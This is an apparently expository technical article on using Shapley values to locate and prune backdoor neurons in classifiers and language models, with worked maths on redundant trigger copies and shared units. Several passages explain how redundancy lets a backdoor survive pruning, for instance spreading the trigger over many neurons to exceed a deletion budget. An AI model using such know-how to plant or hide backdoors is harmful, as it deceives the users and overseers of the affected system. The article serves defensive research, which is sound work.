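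They also replaced the Shapley scores with activations, which measure how strongly each neuron responds to the suspect images. That left an average ASR of 16.37%, but the individual results were split.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after pruning by activation | ASR after pruning by Shapley scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 90.22% | 51.53% | 2.51% |
| Blended | 94.88% | 3.28% | 2.24% |
| SIG | 91.47% | 18.10% | 2.77% |
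| LF | 86.74% | 35.74% | 2.72% |
| WaNet | 89.91% | 0.50% | 0.78% |
| Input-Aware | 90.61% | 1.47% | 1.97% |
| SSBA | 73.44% | 3.97% | 3.28% |

Activations did about as well as Shapley scores on four of the attacks, and marginally better on WaNet and Input-Aware, but they failed on BadNets, LF and SIG. So Shapley scores gave a more reliable defence, though not a better one against every attack. The experiment doesn't include leave-one-out scores, which would be a more informative comparison for redundantly encoded backdoors, because a leave-one-out score can be zero for every copy.

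Shapley scores did badly when too few of the images used to compute them contained the trigger. With about six randomly chosen images, most of them clean, the average ASR was still 65.23% after pruning. The result was similar on VGG19, another network, when Guan, Liang and He used an older detector, TeCo, which could not tell triggered images from clean ones there. The average ASR fell only from 85.40% to 65.59%, whereas with their own detector it fell to 2.64%. A rough imitation of the trigger was good enough for ShapPruning, but images without any trigger give a payoff that has little to do with the backdoor.

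### Where the scores stop being Shapley values

ShapPruning's basic score estimates a real Shapley value, with the ASR on reconstructed triggers as the payoff. The Shapley axioms therefore apply to it, up to sampling error, but not to the later refinements.

The mixture mode combines two Shapley values by a rule that has no axiomatic basis. Suppose that unit P earns 30 points for ASR and 6 for accuracy, while unit Q earns 5 and 0.1. If the payoff were ASR minus accuracy, additivity would give P a score of 24 and Q a score of 4.9, so P would be pruned first. Ghorbani and Zou took this approach to adversarial examples. The mixture mode instead prunes only units that are both near the top of the ASR ranking and near the bottom of the accuracy ranking. If 6 points puts P above the accuracy cutoff, P is kept, however much it contributes to the attack. Whether a unit is pruned depends on the defender's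 cutoff for each ranking and on how all the other units rank, and the Shapley axioms don't determine the cutoffs.

TTBD also changes how it scores accuracy. A unit may help in some coalitions and hurt in others, and its Shapley value can then be close to zero even though removing it would be risky. Guan, Liang and He avoid this by averaging the sizes of the marginal contributions and ignoring their signs:

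φ̂ᵢ = average over all orders of |v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)|

P is again the set of units that come before i. Suppose accuracy is 50% with neither of two units, X and Y, active, 70% with only one active, and 50% with both. X adds 20 points if it joins first and removes 20 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0, and so is Y's. These values sum to the difference in accuracy between the full and empty networks, which is also 0, as efficiency requires. Averaging the absolute changes instead gives each unit a score of 20, so the scores sum to 40 even though the full and empty networks have the same accuracy.

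Additivity also fails, because gains on some images can cancel losses on others when the payoff covers all the images together, but not when the defender scores each image separately. Ghorbani and Zou's hospitals could therefore no longer compute their credits independently and add them up. Symmetry and the null player axiom still hold.

The absolute score is a sensible way to choose which units are safe to delete, because only a unit that never changes accuracy can score zero. A Shapley value of zero can result from large effects that cancel out. TTBD keeps the ordinary Shapley value for ASR, so the change does not affect how copies share credit for the attack. But Shapley's uniqueness theorem does not justify the absolute score.

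### Groups of neurons and repaired weights

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) move further from the original definition of the Shapley value in *Multi-Scale Shapley Adaptation Pruning*. They defend networks that classify electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of brain activity from electrodes on the scalp. The networks predict, for example, whether a person is imagining moving the left hand or the right foot. The attacker's trigger is a train of short pulses in the signal.

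To save computation, the players in this method are large groups of neurons. The defender divides the network into 4 regions and, separately, into 16 sub-regions, and estimates a Shapley value for each group with ASR as the payoff. Every connection in the network then gets a score:

score = Shapley value of its region × Shapley value of its sub-region × its weight

The defender prunes the connections with the highest scores. Each score is a product that includes two Shapley values, but the product is not itself a Shapley value. Two negative values multiply to a positive one, so a group that works against the attack at both scales looks like one that supports it. All connections in the same sub-region also share the same two Shapley values, so only their weights distinguish them. If a sub-region contains two copies of the backdoor and a hundred benign neurons, the Shapley part of the score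 is the same for all of them.

The full method reduced the ASR from over 90% to between 5% and 9% on all twelve combinations of three datasets and four networks. The change in clean accuracy ranged from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of nearly 17 points.

A simpler version of the method, which prunes only once, gives more insight into whether pruning found the whole backdoor. When Li, Yang and colleagues tested it, the ASR averaged about 14% over the twelve cases. After they fine-tuned the pruned networks, clean accuracy recovered from about 60% to 76%, but the ASR also rose to about 36%. They suggest that fine-tuning strengthens trigger weights that the pruning missed. The pruned networks may instead have been too damaged to do anything well, including the attack, since their clean accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing on a two-class task. On either explanation, the low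 ASR straight after pruning overstated how thoroughly the backdoor had been removed. The full method deals with this by repeatedly pruning more connections until the result is satisfactory.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, estimate Shapley values with Deep SHAP, a fast approximation that takes one backward pass through the network instead of removing neurons in many different orders. They run the same triggered image through the backdoored network and a clean one, and score each neuron by the absolute difference between its two values. They then search for new weights for the highest-scoring neurons, rather than pruning them, to lower the ASR while preserving accuracy. This cut the ASR by an average of 98.73% on one network and 99.97% on another.

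This is difficult to treat as evidence about location for two reasons. First, the clean network in the worked example is the same network before the attack, and a defender who had that could simply use it. Second, the absolute difference also rises when a neuron loses an ordinary function. The channel used to illustrate compromise responded to the object in the picture before the attack and much less afterwards, which is not expected of a trigger unit. The paper describes this example as qualitative support. The good repair results don't establish that the method locates backdoor neurons either, because the search optimises the ASR directly and could succeed by adjusting neurons that never carried the trigger.

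### Language models

All of these defences are for classifiers. No published defence seems to use Shapley values to remove backdoors from language models, although several prune neurons or attention heads using other scores.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) searches for words that act like triggers, identifies the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor's activation, and prunes them. Across six open models, this method cut the ASR by more than 95% while intervening on 0.1% of the neurons, and kept 97% of normal performance on average. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* traces backdoors to about 3% of attention heads. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) tests heads one at a time, which amounts to a leave-one-out score. Ablating a single head in the most important layers lowered the ASR by 38.2% to 60.2%, so the heads in those models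 were not perfect copies of one another.

*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) reports weaker results. It compares ways of choosing what to prune, including gradients, reinforcement learning and random selection. On a sentiment-classification task, the best strategy still left 31.71% of triggered texts misclassified for one attack and 28.11% for another.

Li, Han and colleagues also made ten variants of each trigger word by splitting it into syllables or groups of letters, and found that these variants set off the backdoor too. This would make it easier for a defender to use Shapley values, because an approximate reconstruction of the trigger would be enough to measure an ASR. The problem with copies would remain, however, because a substitute word only has to activate enough trigger units to make the attack work, and any units it leaves inactive would still get no credit.

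### What the tests measured

The papers on ShapPruning, TTBD and the EEG method all report ASR (the removal test) and clean accuracy (the selectivity test) after the defence. None of them has an independent list of the trigger units, so none can report recall, the share of the true trigger units that a method finds. Guan and colleagues base their claim that ShapPruning locates poisoned neurons precisely on the fact that the attack stops working.

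How much an attack success rate (ASR) of zero after pruning implies about the backdoor's location depends on the encoding. The earlier toy example has three trigger units. If pruning didn't block their signals elsewhere in the network, an ASR of zero means that enough of the units themselves were removed to stop the attack. When any one unit is enough for the attack, all three must have been removed, so recall is 100%. When the attack needs all three, removing one is enough to stop it, so recall could be as low as 33%.

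The low ASRs in these experiments therefore support Shapley rankings if the backdoors were highly redundant, but provide much weaker support if they were fragile. A direct test would be to build a network with a known number of copies of the backdoor, increase that number step by step, and check where the copies rank. None of the papers on these Shapley-based defences includes such a test.

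## Exact credit when several neurons carry the same trigger response

In a simple enough model, the axioms determine exactly where a Shapley ranking places neurons that carry the same trigger response. In the models below, every unit is either on or off, and the scores contain no sampling error. A ranking that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work in real networks, which are more complicated.

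### The m-of-k game

Suppose that k of a network's units are identical trigger units. The backdoor works on every triggered input if at least m of them are active, and on none if fewer are. The payoff is the ASR, written as a fraction so that 100% becomes 1:

v(S) = 1 if S contains at least m trigger units, and 0 otherwise

Any one trigger unit is enough when m = 1, so the encoding is fully redundant, while the attack needs all of the units when m = k. The first toy network is a game of this kind with k = 3 trigger units and a lead of 6 points to overcome. A push of 10 per unit gives m = 1, a push of 4 gives m = 2, and a push of 2.5 gives m = 3.

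To stop the attack, a defender has to remove at least k − m + 1 of the k trigger units, which leaves at most m − 1 active. This minimum ranges from 1 (when m = k) to k (when m = 1).

### Every trigger unit gets 1/k

Three of the axioms are enough to work out the Shapley values.

- A unit that is not a trigger unit never changes the payoff, so the null player axiom gives it 0.
- Swapping one trigger unit for another never changes the payoff, so symmetry gives them all the same value.
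- The backdoor works in the intact network and fails with every unit off, so efficiency makes the values add up to 1 − 0 = 1.

Each trigger unit therefore gets 1/k, whatever m is.

m drops out because each of the k trigger units is equally likely to be the m-th to join. As units join in random order, the ASR jumps from 0 to 1 when the m-th trigger unit joins, and that unit gets all the credit for that ordering. The credit goes to the first trigger unit to join if m = 1 and to the last if m = k, but each unit's average credit is 1/k for every m.

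The same three steps also give 1/k if the ASR climbs gradually with the number of active trigger units, from 0 with none to 1 with all of them.

Every trigger unit scores above every non-trigger unit, however many copies there are, so the ranking test can still find them. Redundancy lowers each trigger unit's score, but a defender can use that score to count the trigger units, since a score of 0.2 means there are five.

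The scores don't depend on m, so a defender who sees five units with 0.2 each can't tell whether deleting one will end the attack or whether all five have to go. In the earlier two-layer example, the defender didn't know which pair of units to prune. Here the units are identical, so the defender only needs to know how many to prune.

A defender who can measure the ASR on the real trigger can get around this by deleting units from the top of the list and measuring the ASR after each deletion. The defender may have to delete several correct units before the ASR changes. With five copies and m = 1, it stays at 100% through four correct deletions and drops to zero on the fifth.

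### Leave-one-out and Banzhaf scores

Removing one trigger unit from the intact network leaves k − 1, which is still enough for the attack unless m = k. Every trigger unit in a redundant encoding of this kind therefore has a leave-one-out score of 0, the same as a unit that does nothing. Each trigger unit scores 1 only when the attack needs all k of them.

Removing units in pairs helps only if two deletions are enough to stop the attack. With five copies and m = 1, nothing happens until all five are off at once. By Wu and Wang's count, the image classifier ResNet-18 has 4,810 neurons, which makes about 21 quadrillion sets of five to try. (Interaction indices, which score sets of units instead of single ones, are a more practical way to look for such groups.)

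The Banzhaf value, named after John Banzhaf, who wrote about weighted voting in 1965, is a closer relative of the Shapley value. It also averages a unit's marginal contributions, but it gives every subset of the other units the same weight. A trigger unit changes the payoff only when exactly m − 1 of the other k − 1 trigger units are active. Those k − 1 units have 2^(k−1) possible on-off combinations, and the number with exactly m − 1 units on is C(k−1, m−1), the number of ways to choose m − 1 things from k − 1. Each trigger unit's Banzhaf value is therefore

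C(k−1, m−1) / 2^(k−1)

For k = 5 and m = 3 this is 6/16, or 0.375. The table compares the three scores for five trigger units.

| | m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units to remove to stop the attack | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each trigger unit | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Leave-one-out score of each | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Banzhaf value of each | 0.0625 | 0.375 | 0.0625 |

Banzhaf values also pass the ranking test, because all other units get 0. They vary with m, but not very usefully, since the two extreme encodings have the same value. Even with all three scores, a defender can't always tell how many units to remove. The Shapley value is 0.2, the leave-one-out score is 0 and the Banzhaf value is 0.25 both when m = 2 and when m = 4, but the defender has to remove four units when m = 2 and two when m = 4.

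When there are many copies and any one is enough, Banzhaf values also become tiny. Each extra copy halves them, so with 11 copies they are about 0.001, while the Shapley values are still 0.09. A copy gets credit only when the other ten are absent. The Banzhaf value includes each unit with probability 1/2, so all ten are almost never absent together. The Shapley value adds units in random order, and a given copy comes before the other ten one time in 11. The Shapley value is therefore the better of the two for fully redundant backdoors.

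### Lesions, knockouts and hidden duplicates

Neuroscientists and geneticists ran into the same problem long before backdoor pruning existed. They often use a form of ablation, damaging or deleting a brain region or gene and seeing what goes wrong, to work out what it does.

Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, in *Who Does What?*, built a ten-neuron network by hand to challenge methods of this kind. Three of its neurons interacted redundantly, and removing neurons one at a time failed to show that those three mattered. Scoring each neuron by how closely its activity tracked performance also failed, because it gave a high score to a neuron that had no effect on the output.

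Their own method, which isn't based on Shapley values, assigns each neuron a contribution, adds up the contributions of the intact neurons, and fits a curve that predicts performance from this total. After training on 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations of lesions, it identified every neuron that mattered, and its predictions for 230 test combinations correlated with the true results at 0.9978.

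For an m-of-k backdoor, the fitted curve could reveal m, which the Shapley values leave out. The data fit a contribution of 1/k from each trigger unit and a curve that jumps from 0 to 1 when the total reaches m/k, so a defender could read m from the position of the jump. However, other contributions may fit equally well. If m = 1, any positive contributions fit, as long as the curve jumps early enough that any one trigger unit's contribution reaches the jump.

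Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, used the Shapley value instead. Their method, multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, treats the parts of a nervous system as players and performance after various combinations of lesions as the payoff. *Causal localization of neural function*, which presents the same method, argues that most lesion studies have limited ability to reveal interacting elements because they damage one element at a time. Redundancy is only one kind of interaction. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, note that deleting a single gene often has little visible effect, and that duplicates, alternative pathways and overlapping functions may be the reason. They also prefer Shapley values to methods that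 fit contributions by minimising error, partly because the axioms allow only one answer.

In *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?*, Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues used a computer model of yeast metabolism that covers 619 genes. They found that deleting genes one at a time missed about a third of those that contributed significantly to growth. The Shapley analysis gave redundant genes small but non-zero values, much as one would expect from the 1/k result.

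Still, the genes that single deletions did find accounted for up to 96% of the total credit for growth. Deutscher and colleagues found that single deletions did much worse on narrower tasks, such as making one particular amino acid. For some of these tasks, single deletions found only 20% of the contributing genes, which held 40% of the credit. Growth needs all of the cell's constituents, so it depends heavily on the genes that have no backup. A backdoor is probably more like one of the narrow tasks, but that is only an analogy, and the yeast results don't show how redundant backdoors are.

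### The same arithmetic in statistics

Statisticians have a version of the 1/k result, and some consider it a flaw. In *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021) take d perfectly correlated variables that each have variance 1 and always have the same value. The outcome is β times the first variable plus noise. Any one variable then explains β² of the outcome's variance, and adding more explains nothing further. This is the m = 1 game with a payoff of β² instead of 1, so each variable's Shapley value is β²/d.

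Verdinelli and Wasserman object that this is close to zero when d is large, even though the first variable matters a great deal, a problem they call "correlation bias". The leave-one-out score has the same problem, since it falls to zero as the correlation becomes perfect. They would prefer a measure that gives β², the importance the variable would have if it were independent of the rest. They accept that nobody could estimate β² from perfectly correlated data, and regard that as the right outcome.

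The objection has less force for a defender. In the regression, the other variables are stand-ins that get credit only because the analyst refits the model for every subset, and the analyst can't tell from the data alone which variable affects the outcome. In a network, each copy has its own connections to the output, and a defender can switch it off separately. A defender also doesn't need a copy's score to be large, only larger than the scores of harmless units. A score of 1/50 would poorly describe a copy's importance, but in the exact model it is enough to put that copy at the top of the list.

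### Unequal copies

Trigger units are unlikely to be identical in practice. Suppose that A has strength 0.6, B and C have strength 0.3 each, and the backdoor works when the active strengths add up to at least 0.5. A can do this alone, and so can B and C together. The unit that takes the total past the threshold gets the credit for each ordering:

| Order of joining | Unit that gets the credit |
|---|---|
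| A, B, C | A |
| A, C, B | A |
| B, A, C | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, B, A | B |

A's Shapley value is 4/6, or 2/3, and B and C get 1/6 each. This does not mean that deleting A removes two thirds of the backdoor. The ASR stays at 100% without A, because B and C still add up to 0.6.

The order of the list is still right. The attack fails only if the defender deletes A and at least one of B and C, so no pair is better to delete than the two highest-ranked units. Recalculating the scores after each deletion would also help. After A is deleted, the attack needs both B and C, so their Shapley values rise to 1/2 each, and deleting either one stops the attack.

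A backup made of many weak units is easier to overlook. Suppose A stays at 0.6, but ten units of strength 0.05 replace B and C and reach the threshold only if all ten are active. One of the weak units gets the credit only if all ten join before A, which happens in 1/11 of the orderings. So A scores 10/11, or about 0.91, while each weak unit scores 1/110, or about 0.009. A defender who sees these scores might well dismiss the weak units as noise and delete only A, which would leave the ASR at 100%.

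*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) describes a similar case in a trained network. The network was small and had been evolved to play the arcade game Space Invaders. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play. Neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value, yet removing it from the intact network made little difference to the score. Removing either of two input neurons, which ranked lower, did much more damage. Anyone who could delete only one neuron to stop this player should therefore have chosen it by leave-one-out score rather than Shapley value.

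Neuron 0 doesn't seem to have been a simple case of duplication, though. Cutting only the connection that feeds its output back to itself did more harm than cutting any other connection, but removing the whole neuron did almost no harm. Keeping the neuron without its feedback was apparently worse for the network than removing it. So when a unit has a high Shapley value and a leave-one-out score near zero, a defender has reason to suspect that the unit has a backup, but can't be sure.

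### How the payoff creates the redundancy

In all of these games, the copies look redundant because further trigger units can't raise the payoff once the ASR reaches 100%. ShapPruning and TTBD both use this payoff to find trigger units.

A defender could instead use the network's raw score for the attacker's class as the payoff. Suppose each active trigger unit adds its strength to that score. A unit's marginal contribution is then its own strength, whichever other units are active. The Shapley value, the leave-one-out score and the Banzhaf value are all averages of a unit's marginal contributions, so all three equal its strength.

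| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Shapley value, payoff = ASR | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Leave-one-out score, payoff = ASR | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value, payoff = target-class score | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Leave-one-out score, payoff = target-class score | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The network is the same in every row. With the target-class score as the payoff, extra copies don't reduce any unit's credit, and leave-one-out finds every copy with only one test per unit. The weak units in the earlier example score one twelfth as much as A, rather than one hundredth. The defender can also calculate how many units to delete. The strengths add up to 1.2 and the attack needs 0.5, so the defender has to remove more than 0.7, which means deleting A and one other unit.

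Using the network's loss as the payoff, another common choice, does not avoid the ceiling. Loss falls as the network gives more probability to the desired answer, here the attacker's class, so it is already close to zero when the network is confident in that class. In the toy network with three pushes of 10 and a lead of 6, assuming only two classes, the attacker's class wins by 24 points with all three copies active and by 14 with two. Deleting one copy therefore raises the standard loss by less than 0.000001, so the leave-one-out score is again practically zero.

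Switching to the raw score looks worth trying for defenders, and the tools exist. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) extends the lesion-based Shapley method to measure each unit's contribution to thousands of outputs at once, including raw scores of this kind. But there are two difficulties.

The strengths add up only if the trigger units feed straight into the final scores. Copies in earlier layers may all feed a later unit whose output has its own ceiling. If one copy is enough to reach that ceiling, removing another changes nothing in later layers, and the leave-one-out score is zero again even with the raw score as the payoff. The redundancy is then in the network itself, so no choice of output measure will remove it.

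The other difficulty is that the raw score depends on units that have nothing to do with the trigger. If the attacker's class is "speed limit", units that respond to real speed-limit signs may raise that class's score a little on many images. Under ASR, these units are null players as long as they never change the outcome, but under the raw score they get credit and can outrank the copies. A defender could reduce the problem by using the rise in the target-class score when the trigger is added to the same image. By additivity, each unit's value would then be its credit with the trigger minus its credit without it, so a unit that contributes equally in both cases would get zero.

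### Pruning more units than necessary

A defender doesn't need to know m. Exact ASR-based values rank the trigger units at the top, so a defender who always prunes more than k units will remove all the trigger units.

ShapPruning removed about 1% of neurons, which would be 48 of the 4,810 in ResNet-18. In the m-of-k model, 48 deletions are enough to disable the backdoor whenever k − m + 1 is at most 48. This covers any backdoor with up to 48 trigger units, even if each is sufficient alone. It also covers a backdoor that needs 30 of its 60 trigger units, since disabling it takes 31 deletions. The example with one strong unit and ten weak ones is also within the budget because it has only 11 trigger units.

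The deletion budget is too small if 60 neurons carry the trigger response and any one of them is enough to activate the backdoor. Even if the defender deletes 48 of these neurons, the remaining 12 keep the ASR at 100%. An attacker who could arrange this would need to spread the trigger response over only 1.25% of the network's neurons.

A large budget can also damage ordinary classification when there are few copies. With k = 5, the first five deletions remove the trigger units, and the other 43 remove units that score exactly zero for the attack. A zero score doesn't distinguish idle units from ones that ordinary classification relies on. A defender with exact values could stop at the first zero, but estimated values don't clearly separate small scores from zero. Units that the attack shares with ordinary classification can also be among the 48 deleted.

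## How neurons needed for ordinary processing take credit from the copies

In the m-of-k game, the trigger units can carry out the attack without any other units. In a real network, they depend on units before and after them, including shared units, which ordinary classification also needs. Removing a shared unit can stop the attack, as removing every copy would, so the shared unit also gets Shapley credit for the attack. When the copies are redundant, it gets most of the credit.

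### Adding shared units to the game

Suppose that a backdoor has k copies, any one of which is enough, but that it also needs all of a shared units:

v(S) = 1 if S contains all a shared units and at least one copy, and 0 otherwise

As units join in random order, the unit that completes a working backdoor gets all the credit for that order. A copy can do this only if every shared unit is already present and no other copy is. In other words, all the shared units have to join before the first copy does. There are C(a+k, k) equally likely ways to arrange a shared units and k copies in a row, if we ignore which copy is which and which shared unit is which. The shared units all come first in just one of them, so

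copies' joint credit = 1 / C(a+k, k)

The copies split this equally, and the shared units split the rest.

With one shared unit and five copies, the shared unit can be in any of six positions, giving six arrangements. Together, the copies get 1/6 of the credit, or 1/30 each, and the shared unit gets 5/6. With five shared units and five copies, there are 252 arrangements. Each copy gets 1/1,260 of the credit and each shared unit gets 251/1,260, 251 times as much.

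| Shared units (a) | Copies (k) | Credit of each shared unit | Credit of each copy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.833 | 0.033 | 25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.190 | 0.024 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.199 | 0.0008 | 251 |

When there is only one trigger unit, it ties with the shared units because the attack depends equally on all of them. Adding spare copies moves the trigger units down the ranking.

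The copies still score above units that do nothing, but a defender who prunes the highest-scoring units first will start by deleting a shared unit. This stops the attack but damages ordinary classification and leaves every copy in the network. If the defender then fine-tunes the network, other units may take over the deleted unit's function, and the backdoor could work again.

### Gloves and cornfields

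With one shared unit, this is the same game as the glove market, in which a left glove is worth something only when paired with a right one. Shapley tabulated the values for larger markets. With one left glove and five right gloves, the left glove's owner gets 83.3 cents of the dollar and the other traders get 3.3 cents each, matching the 5/6 and 1/30 above. With eight right gloves, the values are 88.9 and 1.4 cents.

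The glove game and the backdoor game differ when there is more than one shared unit. Two left gloves can make two pairs, but a backdoor with two shared units needs both for a single attack. If a pair sells for a dollar, a right glove in a market with two left gloves and five right ones is worth 8.6 cents. In a backdoor with two shared units and five copies, each copy gets less than one hundredth of the credit.

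Another of Shapley's examples shows what happens when the ASR rises gradually with the number of active copies. A landlord owns a cornfield, and the harvest depends on how many peasants work on it. Shapley inserts the landlord at every possible position in the order and averages the harvests that the peasants already present could produce. If the shared unit is the landlord, the copies are the peasants and f(j) is the ASR with j copies active, then

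shared unit's credit = [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k)] / (k+1)

With five copies, the shared unit gets 5/6 of the credit if any one copy is enough for the attack to work. If each copy adds 20 percentage points to the ASR, the shared unit gets 1/2 and each copy gets 1/10. If the attack needs all five copies, the shared unit gets only 1/6, the same as each copy.

Graded responses occur in practice. In *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2020), pruning lowered an ASR from 81.61% to 48.42% while clean accuracy fell by 1.7%. More aggressive pruning lowered the ASR only to 42.99% and reduced clean accuracy further. The all-or-nothing game therefore probably understates the copies' share, though a shared unit can still outrank every copy when the ASR is graded.

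### Networks that collapse

The shared-unit game assumes that a few particular units are indispensable and the rest are irrelevant. A network can also fail because it has lost too many units of any kind. Ghorbani and Zou removed filters one by one from their two networks, in 100 random orders. Inception-v3 stopped working after losing about 10% of its roughly 17,000 filters, and SqueezeNet, their smaller face classifier, after losing about 20% of its nearly 3,000.

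Accumulated damage seems the more likely cause. Removing the ten most important filters roughly halved Inception-v3's accuracy, but a random 10% of the filters includes only one of those ten on average.

Ghorbani and Zou measured accuracy in networks without backdoors, but ASR seems to behave the same way. While estimating scores for ShapPruning, Guan and colleagues found that ASR fell sharply after they removed a small portion of the neurons. In their work on TTBD, Guan, Liang and He report that both accuracy and ASR fell to nearly zero after few removals. Neither paper gives the exact fraction of neurons removed.

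A simplified model can show what collapse does to the scores. A network of n units works perfectly until a fraction q of them is gone, whichever ones they are, and then its ASR drops to zero. It has k copies, any one of which is enough for the attack. It is easier here to remove units in random order than to add them, and the marginal contributions are the same. In each ordering the ASR falls from 1 to 0 once, and the unit whose removal causes the fall gets the credit. This can happen in two ways:

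- **The last copy goes while the network still works.** All k copies must then be among the first fraction q of removals. Each copy is there with probability q, so the probability for all of them is roughly q^k when n is large. The copies share this credit, which gives each of them q^k/k.
- **The network collapses while a copy is still active.** The credit goes to whichever unit was removed at the moment of collapse. Any unit is equally likely to be in that position, so this gives every unit a background credit of about 1/n.

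A copy therefore scores about q^k/k + 1/n, and any other unit scores about 1/n. The table shows the copy's extra credit, q^k/k, as a multiple of the 1/n background.

| Copies (k) | Inception-v3 (n = 17,000, q = 0.1) | SqueezeNet (n = 2,976, q = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,700 | 595 |
| 2 | 85 | 60 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.2 |

In a network like Inception-v3, the extra credit falls below the background at four copies, where each copy gets an extra 0.000025 and the background is 0.000059. In the game without collapse, each copy would have scored 0.25.

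The copies' extra credit is a property of the exact Shapley values, so sampling more orderings can't make it larger. If all the other filters contributed equally, a defender with exact values would still rank the four copies highest, at about 1.4/n each. But 17,000 filters are unlikely to contribute equally to keeping a network running. A filter that is twice as likely as average to be the one that tips the network into collapse scores 2/n, which ranks it above all four copies even when the values are exact.

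The scores depend on how many copies must be removed before the attack stops, rather than on how many trigger units there are. Suppose the attack needs any three of five trigger units, so that it stops once three are removed. The probability that at least three of the five are among the first 10% of removals is about 0.0086, which adds 0.0017 to each trigger unit's score, or 29 times the background. If any one of the five is enough to keep the attack working, each gains only 0.000002.

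### Why a second score for accuracy helps

Guan, Liang and He report that pruning the units with the highest ASR scores can sharply reduce accuracy. They attribute this to the small number of suspect images and the clean images mixed in with them. On a clean image, their "ASR" measures whether the network repeats its original prediction, which is a test of accuracy. Because Shapley values are additive, if two of the six suspect images are clean, a third of every unit's ASR score comes from this accuracy test.

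Their experiment with randomly chosen images, most of them clean, supports this explanation. Average accuracy was 83.73%, compared with 89.67% when their detector chose the images.

The shared-unit game suggests a further reason, which would apply even if every suspect image carried the trigger. Ordinary classification may also need the units with the most credit for the attack. Ghorbani and Zou's adversarial experiment offers some indirect evidence of this overlap. They scored each filter by its credit for the attack minus its credit for accuracy, and found a rank correlation of 0.3 between this score and credit for accuracy alone. If the two kinds of credit were unrelated, the subtraction would tend to make the correlation negative. The positive correlation suggests that many filters that help accuracy also help the attack, although their attack was not a backdoor.

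In ShapPruning's experiments, however, neurons that also serve ordinary processing probably did not dominate the top of the ranking. The basic version prunes by ASR score alone, yet clean accuracy barely fell on most of the ten networks.

Where shared units do dominate, a second score, for accuracy, can separate them from the copies. Copies that stay dormant on clean inputs never affect accuracy, so they are null players in the accuracy game and score zero, while shared units score well above zero. ShapPruning's mixture mode, which prunes only units that rank high for ASR and low for accuracy, would therefore spare the shared units and reach the copies. Guan and colleagues introduced this mode to find neurons that matter to the backdoor but not to overall accuracy, which fits this explanation.

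Subtracting the accuracy score also works in the simplified game. With one shared unit and five copies, suppose accuracy is 1 when the shared unit is active and 0 otherwise. Subtraction changes the shared unit's score to 5/6 − 1 = −1/6 and leaves each copy's at 1/30, so only the copies have positive scores. The same happens for any a and k if accuracy is 1 when all the shared units are active and 0 otherwise: each shared unit scores −1/(a × C(a+k, k)) and each copy scores 1/(k × C(a+k, k)).

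Subtraction also removes the background credit in the collapse model if accuracy and ASR collapse at the same point. A unit that tips the network into collapse gets equal credit under both measures, so the two cancel. Each copy is left with q^k/k, and the other units end up very slightly below zero. A real network may stop working on triggered and clean images at different points, and the background credit would then cancel only in part. The mixture mode compares rankings instead of subtracting scores, so it doesn't cancel this credit.

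Neither an inert unit nor a trigger unit with a low ASR score affects accuracy, so only the ASR score can distinguish them. With five shared units and five copies, that means distinguishing a score of 0.0008 from zero, which is easy with exact Shapley values but not with estimates.

A defender who spares units with high accuracy scores may also leave trigger units in place. In Liu and colleagues' pruning-aware attack, clean and triggered inputs use the same neurons, so the trigger units get credit for accuracy too.

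### Uneven and gradual collapse

Several experiments show that some units matter more than others to keeping the network running, although the collapse model treats them all as equally important. Fine-pruning, for example, removed most of a layer's neurons, starting with the most dormant, and clean accuracy stayed close to normal. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) found that language models need a small set of critical neurons to work. Masking any one of these neurons made little difference. As the experimenters masked more of them, performance stayed near normal and then suddenly collapsed.

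The point at which performance collapses also depends on the task. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) describes switching off attention heads in order of their estimated Shapley values. In a model with 3 billion parameters, performance on one task collapsed after 200 heads with positive values were switched off, while performance on another did not collapse until 400 were off.

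Since Shapley values average over random orders, q should still be measured by random removal. But uneven importance changes how the background credit is divided, probably to the copies' disadvantage, because units that are dormant on clean inputs probably do little to keep the network running. If the copies get no background credit, four copies in a network like Inception-v3 score about 0.43/n each. The average filter scores about 1/n, so the copies could rank below thousands of filters unrelated to the backdoor.

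Training can also change q. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second SqueezeNet with dropout, which switches off random filters during training so that the network learns not to rely on any one of them. Almost half of its filters could be removed, starting with the least valuable, without much harm. If dropout raised q from 0.2 to 0.5, the extra credit of four copies would rise from 1.2 times the background to about 46 times. However, dropout might also lead the network to make more copies of the backdoor, since Ghorbani and Zou presume that it increases redundancy.

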